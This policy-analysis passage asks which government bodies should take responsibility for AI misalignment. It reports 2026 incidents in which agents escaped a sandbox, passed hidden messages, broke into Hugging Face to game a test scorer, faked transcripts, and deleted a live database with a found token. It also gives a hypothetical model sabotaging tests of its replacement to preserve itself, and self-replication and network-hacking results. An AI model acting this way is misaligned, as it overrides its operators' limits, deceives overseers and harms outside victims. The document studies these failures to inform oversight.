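Security services usually start from an adversary with intentions. Executive Order 12333, the main order on American intelligence since 1981, defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, or of international terrorists. Britain's Security Service Act 1989 makes MI5 responsible for protecting national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, foreign agents and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. The words "in particular" leave room for other threats, so MI5's mandate might well cover a misaligned system that endangered the country. But everything on the list involves people with hostile aims, and staff who spend their careers working against such people will probably see that as their job.

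Legislators often begin with human adversaries. In a House hearing on AI and homeland security, Representative Shri Thanedar opened by describing decades of cyber attacks by hostile nations, according to Rev's transcript, *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. When Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 break-in, it alerted the FBI, but the culprit turned out to be neither a human hacker nor a foreign adversary, as PBS reported.

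Security services could still help by gathering intelligence on what foreign developers know about their models, including accidents that the developers or their governments would rather hide. Spying is less suitable for a domestic company, because the law restricts it and an inspector with legal powers could ask for the test results instead. In either case, intercepted messages between engineers show only what the engineers believe about a model. If the model has deceived them, whoever reads the messages will be deceived too.

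Attribution, or tracing an attack to its source, is still valuable because a victim cannot tell at first whether an intruder is a criminal, a foreign state or a stray AI agent. Cohen and colleagues note that OpenAI publicly identified its models as the intruders only some days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. But tracing the attack to a company does not show why the model did it or whether it would do it again. Finding that out takes experiments on the model, which are very different from an intelligence analyst's usual work.

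Deterrence fits misalignment worst. It works by threatening someone with a loss they care about, such as sanctions for a government or prison for a spy. It is unclear whether any threat would deter a model, and a threat to shut it down might backfire. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that capable but misaligned agents could hide their goals and actions to avoid detection or shutdown. A government could threaten the developer instead, but punishing a domestic company for poor safeguards is a job for a regulator or a prosecutor.

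Security services may be more useful as advisers. They have long experience with employees who betray their organisation, so they know how to limit each person's access and watch for unusual behaviour. Google DeepMind has proposed a similar approach to AI, in which a model is treated as an untrusted insider. Security services can also help stop foreign spies from stealing a model's weights, and a government can give them further work on AI, as the June 2026 order did for the National Security Agency. But advising on how to contain a model does not make an agency accountable for what the model does.

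### Consumer protection and Ferguson's claim

Consumer regulators have a better claim than police or security services because they can act without identifying a criminal or an enemy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Neither test requires proof that the company intended harm.

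The law on defective products is similar. American courts generally distinguish three kinds of defect: a product that departs from its intended design, a design that is unreasonably dangerous, and a failure to warn of a danger. Misalignment looks most like a design defect, since every copy of a model has the same weights. In many states, a claimant would have to show that the developer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which may be difficult while nobody knows how to train a reliably aligned model. Private claimants, rather than regulators, also bring most of these cases.

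On 25 September 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event in Austin that he would resist treating AI agents as if they had wills and desires of their own. He said that in many cases where companies said an agent had broken loose, the audit trail showed that people had instructed it to do what it did. "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct," he said, as quoted by Bolt (2026) in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, considers Ferguson's remarks the clearest statement yet by an administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

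Ferguson's agency, the FTC, followed this up quickly. On 30 September, a senior official said it would demand information and testimony from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR, a research group that had investigated some of the incidents for them. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes this as the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents. MLex (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

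The FTC has a real claim to part of the responsibility for AI misalignment. It can compel evidence and sue companies, and has already used its powers against businesses that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) reports that FTC chairman Ferguson suggested the agency's authority over data breaches could extend to AI developers, but stresses that no rule, statute or court ruling yet supports Ferguson's position.

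Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, shares Ferguson's view that people are to blame. He told a House hearing in December that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). He wants the law to require reasonable care in these choices. Someone can therefore be at fault for harm from misalignment even if nobody intended it.

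Ferguson's account of the facts is less convincing than his view of who should pay. OpenAI had told its agents to attack software, in a test of whether models can exploit known vulnerabilities, but it had not asked them to break into Hugging Face to get the answers, which they did. Using unintended means to reach an assigned goal is enough for misalignment, even if the system had not gone rogue. One expert said in Scientific American that it had not, because it did what it was asked to do, by cheating.

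METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by trying to interfere with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). If agents can tamper with an audit trail, it may be incomplete.

In a smaller incident, it is even harder to say that the agent was following instructions. Brinsa recounts how a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem in April 2026. The company had given the agent explicit safety rules. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding the live database and its backups, which took about nine seconds. People had left the token within the agent's reach, so Ferguson could still hold them responsible. But if agents sometimes ignore their instructions,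 companies cannot prevent such harm just by giving better instructions, and somebody has to study how the models behave.

The FTC's claim to responsibility also has gaps, because its powers depend on a link to consumers, which is hard to find when a developer uses a model only internally. However, Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September. If those commitments covered internal models, the FTC might be able to act when a developer broke them.

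Consumer protection also leaves a gap for victims who never bought anything. The interviewer in Austin asked Ferguson about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. A foreign government is not a consumer, although the FTC might argue that some people who use that government's services are.

The FTC may also wait until harm has occurred. The statute lets it act when injury is only likely, but Ferguson has been reluctant to use that power on AI. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury, and warned against punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general tool. The FTC later cancelled the order under his leadership. Zweifel-Keegan describes him as sceptical of applying consumer law to advanced AI before anyone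 has demonstrated harm.

This limit comes from the agency's mission more than its mandate, so a different chairman could relax it. Ferguson does not seem to want a wider role. In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the agency should not be an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). A proposed FTC policy statement on AI concerns companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. Such distortion is deliberate, unlike misalignment, which developers do not choose.

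### A hidden problem inside a developer

Suppose a developer trains a model to help its own researchers and never sells it. During training, the model picks up the aim of staying in use. It behaves well when it recognises that researchers are testing it, but at other times it puts small errors into the code that will evaluate its replacement, so that the replacement looks worse than it is. Nobody has noticed or been hurt. The example is invented, but Hobbhahn warned the Senate hearing that models are getting better at recognising safety tests and will try to hide their true intentions.

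Police would have no grounds for a search warrant, and prosecutors would have no case, because no person has committed a crime and the model works on computers that the company lets it use, so there is no unauthorised access. If executives discovered the problem and lied to investors about it, prosecutors could pursue them for fraud, but that investigation would focus on the lie rather than the model.

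A security service would have no foreign power or terrorist to investigate. It might take an interest if the armed forces wanted to use the model, or if spies tried to steal it. Otherwise it would have little reason to look inside the company, and in a democracy many people would object if it did.

The FTC would have no injured consumer. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act might help, since it lets the agency order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything. The FTC could ask every large developer what its tests reveal about hidden aims, but this developer would truthfully reply that its model had passed. To learn more, the FTC would need people who could test the model themselves. Hobbhahn similarly proposed giving qualified independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development. Such testing is very different from the FTC's usual work on fraud and false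 advertising.

A specialist agency might also miss the problem when a model has fooled its own developer, so it may be unfair to judge these bodies on that case. Suppose instead that one of the company's engineers finds the errors, suspects the model and wants to tell the government. The police would ask what crime had been committed. A security service would ask whether a foreign state was involved, and the FTC would ask which consumers were at risk. Any of them might pass the warning on, but none has the job of finding out whether it is true. If the model later caused a disaster, a legislature would have little reason to blame any of the three for failing to prevent it.

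Premise 2 is therefore roughly right about police and security services, but it needs a small correction for consumer regulators, which focus on injured or misled consumers rather than on faulty products. Premise 3 is too strong. If a company sells an agent that wrecks its customers' data, it is reasonable to call the agent a faulty product, and a careless person will often share the blame. The FTC investigation suggests that a regulator may pursue such cases without a new law.

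A narrower version of premise 3 still holds. Misalignment can build up inside a developer before there is a crime, an adversary or an injured consumer, and none of these three bodies is responsible for looking for it at that stage. This matters most in severe cases, because if people permanently lost control of a system, punishing the company afterwards would not restore control.

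## Who acted when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is the best-documented case so far of misaligned agents harming an outsider. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of independent researchers have all published accounts of it, so we can see who performed each of the five tasks of ownership. It began as a hidden problem inside OpenAI, whose agents had been getting around their restrictions for two months before the attack.

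### How the break-in happened

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the trouble started during training. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. It put the note in Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran so that agents could install software. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, although they were supposed to work in isolation. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time.

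On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to a group of agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The leaders of the response did not realise that the message board existed or what it implied, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July.

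The next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages and a new route to the internet. Many of them were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material, found login credentials that some of its users had exposed online, and broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Within 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

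Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model was involved, and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

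Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI's network, and staff found them on 19 July after an alert about unusual use of internal credentials. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two that it had already replaced. On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

Published counts vary because they cover different groups of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most took no part in the attack.

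The accounts also differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Nobody at OpenAI had intended either, so the behaviour was misaligned on both accounts.

### Who noticed and who assessed

Only companies are on record as having noticed anything wrong. Hugging Face used an AI system to pick out suspicious signals from its security data. OpenAI received warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but did not connect them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he was unsure why leading developers do not analyse their agents' logs, which he considered a basic part of monitoring. People familiar with OpenAI's practices partly explained this in Reuters' *OpenAI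 failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), saying that the company often runs several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the volume of data they generate.

A public body could have learned of the early warnings only if OpenAI had reported them or let inspectors in. Even a reporting duty might have failed, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May.

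OpenAI chose who would assess the incident. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and invited METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

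These researchers were independent, but they worked on OpenAI's terms. They could examine only events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first warning in May. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, with exceptions it notes. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It also acknowledges being aware, while drafting, that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, a concern that a government inspector with a legal right of access would have less reason to share.

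Government testers seem to have played little part in explaining the break-in. OpenAI's July statement cites research by Britain's AI Security Institute on how well models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can sustain long cyber operations. That research concerns what a model can do, not whether it would attack a company without being asked. The other model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. There appears to be no public record of the American testing centre, CAISI, examining either model after the incident.

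### Who could have prevented it

Preventing the attack was up to OpenAI. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on the sandbox to contain them. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings in ways nobody intended. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. OpenAI therefore had at least one measure that might have helped, though using it would have made the test less informative about the models' abilities.

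In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required leading developers to undergo annual outside audits and keep a way to shut their models down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the bill would have covered this incident. It might not have prevented it, however. An annual audit could easily have missed a problem that grew over two months, and OpenAI was able to stop the test on 27 June but saw no need to.

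When the attack happened, the European Commission did not yet have the power to demand evaluations, request access to models or fine their developers. It gained those powers on 2 August, as The Next Web reported, about three weeks later.

The first public attempt to stop such tests was a letter from the attorneys general of 15 US states (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 3 August, they told OpenAI to stop prompting its models to pursue advanced exploits until it could show that it could do so safely. The letter was not a binding order, and OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym on 20 July.

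### Who responded

Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems without knowing who was behind it. It closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the log of more than 17,000 actions, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights.

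OpenAI took longer, needing ten days from the alert on 19 July to find and shut down every copy it was running. It began stopping the tests soon after the alert, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. No agent is known to have resisted the shutdown.

Hugging Face called the FBI before hearing from OpenAI, according to Reuters, which could not establish whether the FBI opened an investigation. The FBI declined to comment, and there appears to be no public record of any later action by it.

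The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian networks, took one known step. On 27 August it added two flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, according to the trade publication Forkast. Forkast calls this the first official federal acknowledgment that AI agents are actively exploiting software. But OpenAI's report links both flaws to the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and that activity was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A listing also identifies software that needs repair, regardless of who attacked it. CISA did what it would have done after a human attack, much as Wilson's account of agencies would predict, and left the model's behaviour to others.

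### Who answered for the result

Many officials have demanded answers from OpenAI. The 15 attorneys general told it to preserve its records and suggested it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation, and he may have more leverage than most. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting, OpenAI made binding security commitments to the state when it restructured in 2025.

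Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success, according to Mission Local. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing in September, and the FTC began demanding information at the end of that month.

All of this holds a company to account. If a public body were responsible for AI misalignment, somebody in government would also have to explain why the break-in was not prevented, as the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission would after a reactor accident. No agency seems to have had to do so. The closest example was a California legislative hearing on 10 August, where Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services had to explain why OpenAI had not been required to tell his office about the attack. He said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

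### Who had to be told

The threshold comes from SB 53, the weaker law that California passed after the veto. It gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

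In July, Arnold and Llerena were uncertain whether the attack met these conditions. They noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's report has since strengthened the case for deception. It found that agents researched how to fake or delete parts of their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful, small-scale fakery. OpenAI replies that the agents were trying to fool automated graders, and that there is little sign they tried to mislead human reviewers. The condition about catastrophic risk remains the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

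California's law is therefore a weaker counterexample to premise 4 than it first seemed. Stix and colleagues describe it as requiring developers to report loss-of-control incidents, but an agent can escape its test environment and attack another company without clearly triggering that duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants the law tightened. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring developers to report any unexpected event that reveals a safety failure or a dangerous new capability, even if nobody has been hurt. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report what its staff saw in May or June.

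European Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them about the break-in before making it public, and that Anthropic had done the same with its own incidents, according to Foo (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees them.

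It is harder to tell whether that duty produces prompt reports. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI reported this to the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but a spokesperson would not say when. The public learned of the episode only around September, from Reuters. If the report arrived months late, the law did little to help officials notice the problem.

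### A false tip in Philadelphia

Government bodies, which could be given responsibility for AI misalignment, have also been affected by it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

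In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026). A false tip that injures nobody would fall far below California's reporting threshold. The police had to rely on Anthropic to find and disclose the mistake, because a made-up tip from an AI agent looks much like one from a person.

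An OpenAI agent also hacked an Australian government website, but the state reporting laws direct reports to American state officials. Lowering the laws' thresholds would not by itself require a company to tell a foreign government that one of its agents had broken in.

### An ownership gap, or ordinary channels working late

One could conclude from these cases that existing arrangements work, but too slowly. Hugging Face stopped the attack with ordinary security methods and called the FBI. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert that exposed the agents, and told the public a day later. State and federal officials then found laws under which they could investigate. If this is right, governments mainly need faster reporting and lower thresholds, and they can have both without making one body responsible for misalignment.

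This reading is fairly convincing for what happened after 11 July, but less so for the two months before, when the misalignment was building up and there was no victim to alert anyone. Nobody outside OpenAI had the job of looking for it then, and the outsiders who later studied the agents needed the company's permission. The cases look more like a gap in responsibility for noticing, assessing and preventing misalignment.

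Whether a government body responsible for misalignment would have closed the gap depends largely on whether it would have changed the decision of 27 June, when OpenAI's responders let the test continue although they knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. An outside regulator would have known less about the system than the responders did, and might have made the same mistake. But the responders worked for a company that wanted its test finished, and a regulator could have required in advance that such activity stop a test automatically. The case for a regulator seems stronger, because such a rule does not require the regulator to understand the agents better than their developer does.

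These cases are also a biased sample. They came to light because a victim noticed or a developer looked through its records and chose to publish, so they provide little evidence of how often misalignment goes unnoticed. They were also mild. The agents stopped once OpenAI shut them down, so it is unclear how any of these bodies would cope with a system that people could not switch off. There is no similar incident in a country where a public body already performed all five tasks, so nobody can say how much sooner such a body would have acted.

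## Cybersecurity agencies as owners of rogue AI agents

A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside what its operators authorised, without a human directing it to. To spread or survive a shutdown, it would need computers to run on, credentials to get into them and perhaps money to rent more. Getting these will often involve breaking into computer systems. Cybersecurity agencies, such as CISA in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain, already deal with break-ins, so they are obvious candidates to take responsibility for at least this part of misalignment.

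### Why a rogue agent resembles an intruder

Most of the former officials and security experts interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) thought that existing security methods still applied after the Hugging Face attack. The agents had found exposed systems, stolen credentials and moved between connected machines, as human hackers do. Leslie Nielsen of the security company Mimecast called an agent "just a fast hacker". Several of these experts sell security products, so they have a reason to recommend better security, but other cases support their view. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

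Defenders also don't need to know why an agent broke in. In the July incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with a partner left the test environment connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. People can disagree about whether this was misalignment or a mistake by the testers, but the victims needed the same help either way.

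The cybersecurity profession grew out of a program that did more damage than its author intended. Soon after Robert Morris released his self-replicating program in November 1988, the Pentagon's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Cybersecurity agencies also respond to incidents that have no attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and CISA worked with the company and other agencies on the recovery. These agencies have staff on duty around the clock, channels for sharing warnings, and contacts at hospitals, banks and power companies, all of which would take a new body years to build.

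Cybersecurity agencies are therefore a partial exception to premise 2, that the missions nearest to AI harm centre on a wrongdoer, an enemy or a faulty product. The exception is partial because their staff spend most of their time on hostile people. The NCSC's annual review for 2026, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, describes AI as unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient. This is a reasonable forecast of misuse, but it leaves out attacks that no hostile actor started.

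### How well AI agents can copy themselves

An AI agent replicates autonomously if it installs a complete working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Under the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the copy needs the model's weights, the software that lets it act as an agent, and an environment in which both can run. Computer worms do something similar with ordinary code. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out that an AI worm could also work out how to use devices it had never encountered.

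In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, an early set of tests of a model's ability to copy itself. They divided this ability into obtaining resources, stealing model weights, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running for a long time. The five models they tested succeeded at many of the steps and were improving quickly, but did not yet pose a credible threat. RepliBench scored the steps separately, so the results don't show whether a model could carry out all of them in sequence.

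*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), written for the research group Palisade, describes a test of a longer sequence of steps. The researchers told an agent to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, find login credentials, and install a copy of a model there. They counted an attempt as a success only if the copy answered requests.

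| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude refusals, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of an open model because they had no access to their own. But Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model that runs on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In one experiment, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and no human intervened after the first prompt.

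The targets were easy, however. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the agent knew the target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

That obstacle may not last. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported that a model with nine billion parameters, tiny by current standards, could run on eight of the nine types of cheap hardware they tried. In simplified tests, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish, and Zhou and Freeman expected models small enough for household devices to catch up by about the end of the year. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman had removed some security steps. *Anthropic's self-replicating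 AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) records a further objection from critics, that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

Zhou and Freeman think such a program might take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about ten in ten days and about a thousand in a month. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to the security company Mandiant, cited by Air and colleagues. A quick response would matter a great deal because there would be no central machine to switch off.

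These tests all measure whether a model can replicate when told to. It is less clear whether a model would do so unprompted. Some models have tried to copy their weights in experiments that gave them a reason to, such as being told they would be replaced. But Air and colleagues note that, as of December 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the success rate it measured had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

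### The December 2026 network test

Models have also become much better at breaking into well-defended networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) describes a test on a fictional company's simulated network. AISI built the network in consultation with the NCSC and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not plant a way in.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier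 simulated networks. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The network had automated defences but nobody watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what they can do.

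The lack of safeguards in the test is less reassuring for misalignment than for misuse. A criminal who uses the public version of a model has to get past the safeguards, but developers sometimes switch them off for internal tests, as OpenAI had done before the Hugging Face attack. The lack of defenders matters more for misalignment, because the test doesn't show whether a security team would have noticed the intrusion in time to stop it.

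AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible advice for potential victims, but it doesn't make a model less likely to attack them.

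### Who leads the American response to an attack

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides the federal response to cyber incidents among agencies. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, leads threat response, which means investigating, collecting evidence, identifying who is responsible and trying to disrupt the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads asset response, which means helping victims protect and repair their systems and warning others who may be at risk. Intelligence agencies support both, and a private victim stays in charge of its own network. The directive defines an incident by the danger to computers and information, regardless of who or what causes it, so a break-in by a rogue AI agent counts.

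If a developer's model broke into a hospital's network, CISA's job would hardly change, because the hospital would need the same repairs as after any other attack. The FBI's job would change a lot, because the developer could identify the attacker from its own records and end the attack by switching off the model, and there might be nobody to charge. The directive does not clearly assign anyone to find out why the model did it.

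In July, OpenAI was the source of an attack, the main witness to it and also a victim, because its agents had seized control of a service on OpenAI's own network. CISA depends heavily on companies volunteering information, but a developer that wants CISA's help as a victim may hesitate to share records that the FBI or a consumer regulator could use against it.

The FBI would have more to do if an agent had copied itself to computers that its developer did not control. It has some experience removing harmful software from other people's computers. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, spying software used by hackers working for China, from more than 4,000 American computers. The FBI did so by sending a command through a server used to control the software. A self-replicating agent might not have such a server, so the same method might not work.

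The legal basis could also be uncertain. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers across the country, but only in investigations of certain hacking offences, which require a deliberate act by a person. Investigators could reasonably suspect at first that somebody had released the agent, but the argument for a warrant might be weaker if they learned that nobody had. A separate provision covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means, but it too applies only when there may have been a crime.

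### Britain and the European Union

Britain divides the work similarly. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and helps the victims of serious attacks, while the National Crime Agency investigates the criminals and sector regulators enforce security rules.

The NCSC might hear about a rogue agent fairly early, because victims report attacks to it. In November 2026, it announced a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had described incidents, which the NCSC attributed to people misusing security-testing software. But the NCSC could easily mistake a rogue agent's attack for ordinary crime, because the developer's records might be the only evidence that no human had directed the agent.

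The NCSC also leaves the study of models' behaviour largely to AISI. In September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* described a test of whether a model would attack unauthorised targets. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A cybersecurity agency can use such results to prepare for attacks without running the tests itself.

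ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is less directly involved in emergencies. It gives advice, runs exercises and supports a network of national response teams, which do most of the work with victims. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, important companies and public bodies must warn their national authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Each country sends ENISA a summary only every three months, which is far too slow for an agent whose copies might double in number every few days. The organisation that suffers the incident is also the one that must report it. If an American developer's agent broke into a Spanish hospital, the hospital would have to report it to the Spanish authorities, while the developer would have to report to the EU AI Office.

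### CISA's position in Washington

In August 2026, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading on cyber threats. Sixteen sectors already have this status. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the designation gives companies access to often free federal help, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal with Terrence Kelly, argued that CISA was the best choice because it already manages eight sectors and can coordinate across departments.

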